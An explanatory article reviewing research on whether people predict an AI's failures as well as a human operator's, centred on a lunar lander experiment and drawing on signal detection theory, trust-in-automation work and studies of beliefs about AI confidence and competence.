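# How people misjudge the reliability of AI compared with human operators, and what it means for human-AI teams

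## What does it mean to judge how reliable an AI or a person is?

People who work with or oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to judge how often it is right and when it is about to go wrong. People have always had to judge each other in the same way, as a surgeon does with a trainee or a captain with a first officer. Research on how people judge machines developed in aviation, nuclear power and factories, decades before today's AI. Researchers now also study whether people judge an AI as accurately as they judge a person who does the same job.

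Suppose a supervisor watches on a screen as a human operator brings a craft down towards a pad. The craft drifts left, tilts and corrects itself, and the supervisor has perhaps ten seconds to decide whether to take over. If the supervisor takes over too late, the craft is lost. Taking over from an operator who would have landed safely wastes time and fuel, and the craft may still be lost because the supervisor hasn't been flying it. An AI then flies the next approach with the same craft, pad and screen. Does the supervisor decide as well when the AI is flying? A lunar lander experiment has put people in much this position.

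Everyday talk about "trusting the machine" runs together four quantities that matter here:

- *Reliability* is how often the AI or the human operator succeeds. An AI that lands 95 approaches out of 100 is 95% reliable.
- *Believed reliability* is how often the supervisor thinks it succeeds. The supervisor may say 99%, perhaps from a general expectation that machines hardly ever err (the "perfect automation schema"), or 80%, after seeing one bad crash. *Calibration* is the match between this belief and the true figure.
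- *Predictability* is how accurately the supervisor can foresee whether a particular attempt will succeed.
- *Perceived predictability* is how accurately the supervisor believes they can foresee it.

Reliability is an average over many landings, and any belief about reliability is about that average, but a person deciding whether to take over is always judging the one landing now on the screen.

### Reliable but unpredictable, poor but predictable

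Suppose the AI fails on 5 of every 100 approaches, and nothing on the screen shows the fault until it is too late. The supervisor has read the logs and knows the 95% success rate, so is perfectly calibrated, but still can't tell which landings will fail. The best guess before every landing is that it will be fine, which is right 95 times in 100 and misses all five crashes.

A different AI also lands 95 approaches in 100, but it fails in every strong crosswind and at no other time. A supervisor who has learned this takes over for those five approaches and leaves the AI alone for the rest. A third AI lands only 40 approaches in 100 and fails whenever the pad lies in shadow. It performs poorly but is fully predictable, and if its supervisor can land the 60 shadowed approaches by hand, the pair will lose fewer craft than the first AI and its supervisor do.

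*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws the same contrast with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, another as the fog gets thicker, and two depend on both. The last two follow no pattern that a simple formula could capture. Passengers would have good reason to prefer some of these cars to others, but the average doesn't help them choose. An expert-panel glossary by Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), also separates the two ideas, because a system's failures could be predictable.

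The Valencia and Cambridge group also defined a system's unpredictability formally. It is the average error of the best predictor in a given family, where each predictor has limited data, memory and computing time and assigns a probability to each outcome. Predictability therefore always depends on both the system and whoever is predicting it. The crosswind AI, for example, is predictable only to a supervisor who knows about crosswinds. Under this definition, a system that always fails is as predictable as one that always succeeds.

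Such an average can mislead when used to score supervisors. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). For a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecaster scores 0.21 on average. For the AI with the invisible fault, a forecaster who says "95%" every time averages 0.0475, which looks far better. But neither forecaster can tell which attempts will succeed, and the second score is lower only because crashes are rare.

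### Hits, false alarms and d′

Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book, avoids this problem. Here, the signal is a coming failure. A hit is when the supervisor predicts a failure and the landing would have failed, a miss is when the supervisor stays quiet and the landing fails, and a false alarm is when the supervisor predicts a failure but the landing would have gone well. The hit rate is the share of failures that the supervisor predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good landings that the supervisor predicted would fail.

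The theory pictures each approach as giving the supervisor an impression of danger, weaker or stronger. Impressions from doomed approaches form one bell curve, those from good approaches form another, and the two overlap. The supervisor sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and calls a failure whenever the impression passes it. In the simple version that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses, both curves have the same width, and sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is 0 the curves coincide and the supervisor cannot tell failures from successes at all. The formula is

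d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A companion figure, the criterion c, gives the position of the threshold and is −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A negative c means that the supervisor calls failures on thin evidence, a positive c that they want a lot of it.

The figures in this example and the table are invented. Suppose the supervisor watches 100 landings by a human operator, of which 20 fail. The supervisor raises the alarm on 16 of the 20 failures, a hit rate of 0.80, and on 16 of the 80 good landings, a false-alarm rate of 0.20. These rates give d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. The table adds three more cases, each with 20 failures in 100 landings.

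| Case | Failures called (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | d′ | c | Correct calls (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor watching a human operator | 16 | 16 | 1.68 | 0 | 80 |
| The same supervisor watching an AI | 12 | 32 | 0.51 | 0 | 60 |
| A jumpier supervisor watching the human operator | 19 | 40 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 59 |
| A supervisor who calls one landing in ten at random | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.28 | 74 |

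The AI and the human operator are equally reliable here, at 80%, but the supervisor's d′ drops by about 1.2 when the AI takes the controls. This drop is the *predictability gap*. The jumpier supervisor predicts the human operator about as well as the first one does, but looks much worse by the count of correct calls because they are quicker to call a failure. The supervisor who calls landings at random gets more calls right than the one who was trying to predict the AI.

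Real data also show that similar accuracy can hide different thresholds. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people who worked alone. Participants were detecting a theme rather than an AI's failure, so the result applies to supervision only by analogy, but studies that report only accuracy could miss a similar shift.

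The right threshold for taking over from an AI depends on how bad each kind of error is and on the relative skill of the person and the AI. If a crash is a thousand times worse than a needless takeover, a supervisor is right to take over even when a crash is unlikely. The model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes between a person's ability to tell good AI advice from bad and their general tendency to accept or reject it. A tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate. When the two are about equally accurate, it is best to have no tendency either way.

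d′ has two practical limits. First, if an AI fails only 5 times in 100, a single extra catch moves the hit rate by 20 points, so a trustworthy estimate needs many landings. Second, d′ doesn't measure perceived predictability, so someone has to ask the supervisor about it. The supervisor in the second row caught 12 of the AI's failures. If they believe they caught 16, they are wrong about themselves as much as about the AI, and neither the landing record nor the AI's reliability figure would show the error.

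### Trust, reliance and intervention

*Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person, so the definition is useful for comparing the two. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving it in control. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system but doesn't determine whether they do. A supervisor may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but leave it on because they are too busy to fly manually.

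The terms for mistaken reliance on automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. Designers had often ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. In a hypothetical example, an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly on only 1% of healthy flights, but a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand. In 100,000 flights, it will sound 99 times for a real fault and 999 times for none, so a crew can learn from experience to ignore it.

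Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. By contrast, workers at some paper mills rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

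Lee and See's remedy was calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They credit the idea to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994), and discuss it alongside two concepts that people now quote less often. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in what the system can do produces only a small drop in trust. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the system as a whole or to a particular function at a particular moment. A supervisor whose trust in the lander falls when the crosswind rises has high specificity in time, which is close to what predictability requires. A supervisor without this specificity can still have trust that is perfectly calibrated on average.

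More recent research on AI advice uses narrower terms. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In the landing example, leaving the AI in control of a landing that fails is over-reliance, or a miss in signal detection terms. Taking over from the AI when it would have landed successfully is under-reliance, or a false alarm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure reliance objectively and argues that trust questionnaires cannot replace such measures. Someone can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

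Even the objective measures differ in what they count as over-reliance. Suppose a person starts with the wrong answer, the AI offers the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. Ten of the 22 studies used a scheme that counts this as over-reliance. Another ten used a scheme that excludes it because the AI's advice changed nothing. Rates of over-reliance from the two sets of studies are therefore not directly comparable, and a reader should check which scheme produced a figure before drawing conclusions from it.

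Intervention means stopping, correcting or taking over from the AI or the human operator during the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include escalating a case or retraining the system afterwards. In its account, intervention requires an overseer who understands enough to recognise that action is needed and has enough control to carry it out. A supervisor with a high d′ but a takeover button that responds five seconds late meets only the first requirement.

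### Why compare an AI with a person at all?

A d′ of 0.51 for an AI's landings is hard to interpret alone. The AI may be opaque, or landings may be hard to predict whoever is flying, because gusts arrive without warning. Having a human operator fly the same approaches on the same screen separates the two explanations, since difficulty that comes from the task should show up in both conditions. Many workplaces also face this comparison when an AI takes over a person's job and the supervisor stays on. Supervisors have a lifetime of practice at reading other people, so their judgments of the human operator show roughly how well they can do when their habits fit the case.

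Using a human operator as the standard is still open to dispute. Gaube and colleagues say overseers should check an AI against performance thresholds, legal standards and professional norms, and they don't include a human operator. If the rule allows one crash in a million landings, an AI that crashes more often breaks it, even if people would have crashed just as unforeseeably. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also points out that many AI systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, are meant to outperform human experts, who then become their overseers. A human standard may be too low for such a system, and for a task that no person can do, there is no human operator to compare the AI with.

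The size of the predictability gap also depends on who was flying, since a veteran with smooth habits may be far easier to predict than a nervous beginner. It depends on the supervisor too. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists alternatives to human prediction, such as the system's own confidence estimates or a separate model trained on the system's past successes and failures. One of these might predict crashes that look random to everyone in the control room, so a low d′ for human supervisors doesn't show that the AI's failures lack a pattern.

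These objections matter most when someone has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, and the human benchmark is a poor guide for that decision. For testing whether people misjudge AI in particular, it seems to be the only suitable benchmark, provided the experimenter matches the failure rates and says who the human operators were. However, the predictability gap is only the difference between two scores, so a supervisor who cannot foresee any crashes, by either the AI or the human operator, has a gap of zero.

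## Can people tell when an AI will fail as well as they can tell when a person will?

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested this with 119 students, using a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on the moon. The students predicted a human operator's landings better than an AI's, by about nine percentage points, and did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from this result.

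### The lunar lander experiment

The students, whose average age was 24.6, came to a laboratory in Zurich in June 2022 for sessions of about an hour. They saw a few good and bad landings and then played 30 rounds themselves, using the keyboard to fire the main and side engines and bring the craft down between two flags before time ran out. They learned the result of each round but earned nothing for it. The game was new to most of them. On average they landed successfully in 10.5% of their attempts, and most of them never landed at all.

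Each student then watched 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human operator, in separate blocks. Every recording stopped at a random point between 50% and 75% of the way through, and the student predicted whether the craft would land safely. In each block 12 landings succeeded and 8 failed, so the AI and the human operator were equally reliable. Students got no feedback on their predictions. At the end the researchers drew one landing from each block at random and paid eight Swiss francs for each of the two that the student had predicted correctly. Before learning how they had done, students also estimated how many of their 20 predictions in each block were right, and they earned a bonus if an estimate was within one of the true number.

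The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, playing many rounds and gradually shifting towards whatever had worked. Agents like this usually land better than people, so the researchers adapted the set-up until the two succeeded equally often. Some students could see on the screen throughout whether an AI or a human operator was flying, while the researchers hid this from the others.

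### How well the students predicted

The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The last two are arithmetic on those group averages.

| Who was flying | Successes predicted correctly | Failures predicted correctly | All landings | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, named on screen | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% | 0.40 |
| Human operator, named on screen | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% | 0.93 |
| AI, identity hidden | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 0.41 |
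| Human operator, identity hidden | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% | 0.82 |

Students predicted the AI's landings less accurately than the human operator's, both when the landings succeeded and when they failed, and all four differences were statistically significant. When students knew whether the AI or a person was flying, they missed 46% of the AI's failures and 34% of the human operator's. They also expected a crash on 38% of the AI's good landings, against 30% of the human operator's. Hiding the operator's identity made no significant difference. The AI was therefore harder to predict because of how it flew, not because of the students' ideas about AI.

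When the AI was named as the operator, the students' hit rate for failures was 0.542 and their false-alarm rate was 0.384, so d′ is 0.105 + 0.295 = 0.40. For the human operator, d′ is 0.410 + 0.519 = 0.93. Under the usual bell-curve model, a student shown one landing that will fail and one that will succeed would correctly pick out the failure about 61% of the time with a d′ of 0.40, and about 74% of the time with a d′ of 0.93. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the students weren't very good at predicting the human operator's failures either.

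These d′ values are rough, because each student saw only eight failures per block and because calculating d′ from averages over many students tends to give a slightly lower value than averaging each student's own d′. The thresholds, computed in the same way, are all within 0.1 of zero, so the students were about equally willing to call a failure whoever was flying, and the gap in d′ comes from how well they told failures from successes.

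A student who had answered "success" every time, without looking at the screen, would have been right on 60% of landings. On the AI's landings the students averaged about 58.6%, slightly worse than that. (No student actually used this strategy, as Kandul and colleagues note.)

This result is less bad than it sounds, because a d′ above zero means that the students were picking up something real about the AI's landings, whereas always answering "success" catches no failures. The students lost accuracy by acting too readily on weak evidence, predicting failure on about 45% of the AI's landings. If the bell-curve model is right, someone with a d′ of 0.40 who wants the most correct answers in this game should predict failure on only about 15% of them. That person would be right just under 62% of the time, barely better than someone who always answered "success". For the human operator, the best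 achievable score was about 69%, and the students came within about a percentage point of it.

Counting correct answers made sense in the game because both kinds of mistake were equally serious. For a supervisor who can take over, one kind is usually more serious than the other.

### What the students believed about their predictions

The students' estimates of how many AI landings and how many human landings they had predicted correctly did not differ significantly, whether or not they knew who was flying. In Kandul and colleagues' regression, the average difference between the two estimates was zero, with a standard error of one percentage point, while the actual difference in accuracy was about nine points.

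On average, students estimated their own score fairly accurately for the AI and slightly too low for the human operator. The regression coefficients imply that they believed they scored about 61% on both, when they actually scored roughly 58% for the AI and 67% for the human operator. In a block of 20 landings, each error amounts to about one landing or less.

Only the better players tended to overrate their ability to predict the AI. For every 10 points higher a student's own landing rate was, they rated their predictions about 2 points higher, but those predictions were no more accurate. The abstract in the University of Zurich's repository states that participants overestimated their predictions, but the published version adds an important qualification, "at times".

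Kandul and colleagues worry that people who don't realize they are worse at predicting an AI's failures than a person's won't try to improve. The misperception in this experiment is about how the two compare, so the worry seems right for some decisions. A manager who replaces a human operator with an AI and expects supervisors to foresee trouble as well as before will give them too little time or help. But a supervisor who correctly believes that they can predict only about 60% of the AI's landings already has a good reason to ask for help, whatever they believe about how well they can predict people.

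A study of a quite different system also found that people's sense of predictability can stay the same while their predictions get worse. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, gave 200 people a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It adds up scores for individual words, so it makes systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Each participant saw 20 reviews with the program's labels, half of them wrong, and then predicted its labels for new sentences. For some participants, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. Two of the example sentences appeared twice so that people could notice that the program might label the same sentence differently. Participants who saw the noisy version predicted its labels less accurately, but rated it as no less predictable on a six-item questionnaire.

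Across all 200 people, the correlation between the questionnaire score and the share of correct predictions was only 0.05. In a model that also accounted for trust and several other ratings, people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better, while those who trusted it more predicted it worse. People's sense of how well they can predict the program may therefore be somewhat informative, but not enough to replace a test.

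This is weaker support for the lander result than it first appears. Only 25 people saw each level of noise, too few to rule out a modest drop in the ratings. Schuff and colleagues also did not test a human operator. People might be just as slow to notice when a person labels reviews erratically, in which case the failing would not be specific to AI.

### Does being good at the task help?

In the lander experiment, students who were better at landing the craft were not clearly better at predicting when a landing would go wrong. In a regression on predictions of the AI and the human operator together, a student who landed every practice round was estimated to predict about one percentage point better than a student who landed none, with a standard error of three points. When organisations put experienced practitioners in charge of an AI, they rely on the idea that people who can do a task are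 better at seeing when it is going wrong.

More skilled students were still more confident in their predictions. By the regression's estimates, a student who landed 40% of their practice rounds would expect to be right about 68% of the time. They would be right about that often with the human operator, but only about 59% of the time with the AI. A student who never landed would expect to be right 59% of the time with either, which is accurate for the AI but too low for the human operator. If this pattern held elsewhere, an organisation that chose its most skilled people as supervisors would get supervisors who were more confident but no better at predicting when an operator would fail.

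There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this estimate. Few students could land at all, so we can learn little from it about the effect of real mastery, and 30 rounds of a game are hardly comparable to a pilot's 3,000 hours of flying. The researchers also measured skill rather than assigning it, and the students who played well may have been more confident people to begin with. Kandul and colleagues suggest training some participants and not others, which would settle that. The students also practised only the task, and never got to practise prediction with feedback on each guess.

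### Why the AI was harder to predict

Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the humans and the AI flew. Human players tended to steady the craft above the middle of the screen and then lower it between the flags. The AI tended to fly outside the flags, then slide along the ground into the space between them. The researchers did not teach it this method, which emerged from training that rewarded successful landings.

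Someone used to watching humans fly probably assumes that a craft outside the flags is in trouble. When the AI flies outside them on both good and bad landings, this cue doesn't help predict failure, and the student has to find another without ever learning which guesses were right. This fits the finding that hiding the operator's identity changed little, since the flying was the same whether or not students knew who the operator was.

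Still, the experiment didn't test this explanation directly, because it had neither an AI that flies like a person nor a person who flies like the AI. The gap may also come partly from when the recordings stopped. If the AI's landings depended on the final slide, and that slide came in the last quarter or half of the recording, the part the students saw may have held less information about the outcome. A human operator hovering steadily over the pad at the same point has already completed most of the landing. If this explanation is right, better judges would also have struggled to predict the AI's landings.

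One way to find out would be to train a computer model on the same shortened recordings. If the model predicted both operators' outcomes equally well, the recordings contained enough information and the students failed to use it. If it also did worse on the AI, the AI's outcomes were harder for anyone to predict from those recordings. In the first case, supervisors could perhaps learn to read the AI's unfamiliar style. The second would call for a different remedy, because supervisors can't recognize a fault before it shows.

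Familiarity also complicates the comparison. The students had just crashed a few dozen times themselves, so they had recent experience of how human landings go wrong but none of how this AI's landings did. If this experience helped, students with more successful landings should have predicted the human operator better, since they had seen both outcomes. The overall skill result shows no sign of this, although that analysis did not look at the human operator separately.

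### How far the result carries

With 119 students each making 40 predictions, the gap between these two sets of recordings is unlikely to be a fluke. But one agent flew all the AI recordings, and the students heard that a single human operator had flown the others. Adding more students would not fix this, because another agent trained on the same game might have come straight down between the flags, and a different human operator might have flown erratically. To show that AI is harder to predict than people in general, a study would need many agents and many operators, and ideally several tasks.

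The students also could not intervene in the landings they watched. A supervisor who can take over will probably watch differently. Failures made up 40% of the landings, far more than anyone would accept from a system in regular use. Kandul and colleagues say that supervisors of a reliable AI would shift their attention towards detecting mistakes. They add that their study paid the same for correctly predicting a success as for correctly predicting a failure, which could have hidden any difference between the two tasks.

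The sideways slide was the behavior of one small neural network from 2022, and it has little to do with how a language model writes software in 2026. People also judged their predictions to be equally good when they weren't. Because that finding is about people, it could well hold for other systems that behave in unfamiliar ways, but it would take a new comparison to show that. Kandul and colleagues don't conclude that people should replace AI systems, because an AI that performs better may be worth some loss of predictability.

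### Predicting what an AI will do

Other experiments have asked people to predict only an AI's behavior, not a human operator's. They can't measure the predictability gap between the two, but they help show when people can predict an AI accurately.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports some of the most encouraging results. Adversarial images are pictures made or altered so that an image-recognition system mislabels them, such as a golden blob that the system labels "bagel". The researchers showed 200 people 48 such pictures, each with two labels, and asked which one the system had chosen. People picked the system's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 98% of them did better than chance. Most people still favored the system's first choice when the alternative was its second choice, which was "pretzel" for the golden blob. In another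 experiment, people saw handwritten digits with a few altered pixels and had to say which digit a system had mistaken each one for, and 89% of them did better than chance.

People didn't seem to need a theory of the machine to predict its answers. In a further version of the experiment, the researchers dropped all mention of thinking like a machine, showed people the same pictures and asked, "What is this?", with 48 labels to choose from. Of these people, 90% agreed with the machine more often than chance, compared with 88% of those who had tried to guess its answer. They could say what the picture looked like to them, and the machine had often used similar features.

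The task was also easier than a supervisor's in one way, because participants knew that the machine had made an error with the altered digits and only had to say which one. A supervisor has to predict whether there will be an error. Someone could be very good at guessing that a system will confuse a 4 with a 7 and still have no idea which 4s it will get wrong.

People can do worse than chance at predicting an AI's choices when those choices don't resemble a person's. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 students predicted the moves of an agent in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. At four of these points, at least 75% of the students who saw no explanations predicted the move correctly. At others, every group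 scored 25% or lower. At one point, the agent attacked an enemy fort elsewhere on the map and left a friendly unit in danger, which 77% of students failed to predict. Many had expected it to attack an enemy tank, either because the tank was weak or because it threatened the friendly unit.

By this stage the agent always chose the move it had scored highest, so its choices weren't random. A score below chance therefore suggests that students had a definite but wrong idea of what it would do. Their intuition misled them, whereas people in the lander experiment had weak evidence about the AI. The same students could predict the same agent very well a few moves earlier or later, so any single figure for how predictable the AI is depends heavily on which situations the experimenter picked.

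They also did not improve over the 14 decisions, although they saw the agent's actual move after each one. Fourteen decisions is little practice, and the situations varied in difficulty, so this result doesn't show that people can't learn.

One problem with such studies is that marking each prediction right or wrong discards a lot of information when the AI has many options, as Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. In one of their studies, 86 people predicted an agent's next move in a game like noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares. A random guess is right less than 3% of the time, and choosing the square the agent rated second-best scores zero, the same as choosing the one it rated worst. They propose partial credit based on how highly the agent rated the chosen square. The lander experiment avoids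 this problem because a landing has only two possible outcomes, but for the same reason its scores can't show whether a student nearly understood the AI or didn't understand it at all.

There is less evidence on how well people can predict when language models will succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that Nicholas Carlini tested people on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and found them only marginally better than chance at predicting its performance. Like the studies above, his test did not measure how well people predict a person's performance, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about where AI systems will struggle are still unreliable because the systems' abilities are so unlike a person's.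 It bases this claim on earlier research and proposes measuring a system's abilities against the demands of each task instead of relying on intuition.

### Feeling that one understands people

The students in the lander experiment thought they predicted the AI and the human operator equally well. In other research, people are quite sure they understand human decision-makers better than algorithms.

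*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments with about 400 people in each. Participants considered either a person or an algorithm doing the same job, and rated how well they understood the decision process from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave this rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail. Psychologists often use this explanation step to expose the illusion of explanatory depth, because people who try to explain how something works often discover that they can't.

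| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Whether a job applicant is suitable | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows disease | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People at first rated the judge, the recruiter and the radiologist clearly higher than the algorithms. Having to explain lowered the ratings for both humans and algorithms, but much more for the humans. The judge's rating fell by 2.13 points, compared with 0.93 for the algorithm.

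Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume that the judge or radiologist makes the decision much as they would themselves. In one test, they told some people that judging a defendant's risk is easy for ordinary people and others that it is very hard. Those told it was easy had a larger illusion of understanding the judge (a drop of 1.38 points after explaining, against 0.48), but their illusion about the algorithm did not differ significantly. In the other test, some people first described how they differed from a radiologist. This cut the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 to 0.36 but had no significant effect on the drop for the algorithm.

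*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments on medical decisions with 2,699 people. Participants overrated their understanding of how human providers make decisions, so they claimed to understand those decisions better than those made by algorithms. This made them more reluctant to use the algorithms.

People claimed an advantage with humans here, but not in the lander experiment. The timing of the question may explain much of the difference. Bonezzi and colleagues' participants gave their high ratings before they had tried to use their understanding, and the ratings fell once they had tried. The students in the lander experiment gave their estimates after 40 attempts at prediction, with money at stake for an accurate answer. Perhaps they would have claimed a large advantage with the human operator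 before the first landing, but Kandul and colleagues didn't ask them then. The studies also asked about different things, since understanding how someone makes decisions is different from predicting what they will do. A passenger can have no idea how a bus driver decides when to brake and still predict very well that the bus will stop at a red light.

The word "illusion" can also be read too strongly. Bonezzi and colleagues showed that people lose confidence in their understanding when they have to explain it. They did not check anyone's explanation against how a real judge or radiologist works, or ask anyone to predict a decision. Their results are therefore compatible with people being better at predicting other people than AI, and the lander experiment suggests that in at least one case they are. People may have a real advantage with human operators, feel sure of it for poor reasons, and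 then fail to notice it when they look back on their predictions.

It is also easy to make people feel that they understand an algorithm. Cadario and colleagues found that brief interventions that made people feel they better understood a medical algorithm also made them more willing to use it, and an advertising campaign for a skin cancer app gave a similar result. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people felt they understood an algorithm if they believed an explanation was available, even if they hadn't read it. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds.

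## What do people expect of an AI compared with a person doing the same work?

In the lunar lander game, hiding who was flying did not significantly change people's predictions, but their ideas about AI have more influence on how reliable they think it is. People who know nothing about a particular AI tend to expect it to do better than a person on tasks with a right answer. After seeing it fail, they may lose more confidence in it than they would in a person, though several experiments have found no such difference.

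### Before any evidence

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers in the United States to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated how many questions they and a partner had each got right. Half of the workers had an AI partner and half had a human one. The human partners were the five best and five worst scorers among 34 people tested earlier. The AI partners were language models chosen because they scored about as well as these people on each topic.

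A third of the workers never saw any scores, so their estimates show what people expect without information about performance. On average, they rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on a set of 12 questions (25 percentage points) and the other person 0.8 points above themselves (about 7 percentage points).

The workers knew only that their partner was an AI, so it was reasonable for them to expect it to know more capital cities than a stranger would. Kelly and colleagues had deliberately made the AI score no better than people. How people respond when the scores prove them wrong matters more than the expectation itself.

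The other two-thirds of the workers saw their own and their partner's true scores after every set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end of the 16 sets, most of the initial difference had gone, but they still rated the accurate AI about 0.6 points, or one question in 20, above the equally accurate person. For the weak partners, the difference was about 0.2 points, which may not mean much because the partners were matched only approximately. Few people get to check an AI's answers as systematically as these workers did, over 192 questions.

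Workers also expected an AI's abilities to be more even across topics than a person's, but the human and AI partners' scores varied between topics in much the same way. In the first round, workers with a weak AI partner underestimated its scores in mathematics and video games. After seeing the scores, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including these two. They learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but their estimates stayed too close to its overall average.

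For a supervisor, this second mistake could be more harmful than the first. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on one kind of case and 80% of the time on another. A supervisor who believes it is right about 90% of the time on both will waste effort checking the first kind and miss errors in the second.

### Where the expectations come from

Kelly and colleagues analyzed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats the number of correct answers as a noisy function of ability minus difficulty:

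score = f(a − d)

Here the researchers applied it to beliefs, so *a* is how able a worker thinks the partner is, and *d* is how hard the worker thinks the questions are for that partner. They could then ask whether people base these beliefs on their view of themselves.

For human partners, the best-fitting model assumed that workers start from their own ability, adjust up or down, and expect the same questions to be hard for both. For AI partners, the best-fitting model had no link to how workers saw their own ability, although it fitted only narrowly better than the others. The pattern was clearer among workers who saw no scores. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for another person, but they gave an AI much the same score however well they thought they had done.

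This is sensible if questions that are hard for people are not especially hard for the AI. But it also means giving up a useful cue. People who find a question difficult normally take that as a sign that a colleague might get it wrong too, but these workers hardly did so with the AI.

### Reading confidence into a machine

People also see more confidence in a machine's choices than in a person's identical choices. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments with 506 people in the final samples. They preregistered all seven, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. In most of the experiments, people watched another agent make a series of choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent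 seemed, from 0 to 100. The agent was either "another person" or a machine, but the behavior of both came from the same data.

| What people watched | Confidence credited to AI | Confidence credited to person | Difference in rated competence (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faint patterns, with human-like timing (AI shown as a robot) | 54.2 | 45.7 | 0.70 |
| Finding faint patterns, with fast, regular timing (AI shown as a robot) | 64.2 | 52.1 | 0.64 |
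| Finding faint patterns, with fast, regular timing (AI described as an algorithm) | 56.8 | 48.0 | 0.83 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 | 0.63 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.10 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and is unrelated to the sensitivity measure d′. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. In the first four experiments, people also rated the machine as more trustworthy, by 0.33 to 0.69 standard deviations. The third experiment had no pictures of the agents, so only the label differed.

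The exception was emotions, where the AI had no significant advantage in confidence, competence or trustworthiness. Here, people had more confidence in whichever agent they watched second. Those who watched the AI first had more confidence in the person (73.2 against 68.9), while those who watched the person first had more confidence in the AI (71.0 against 67.4).

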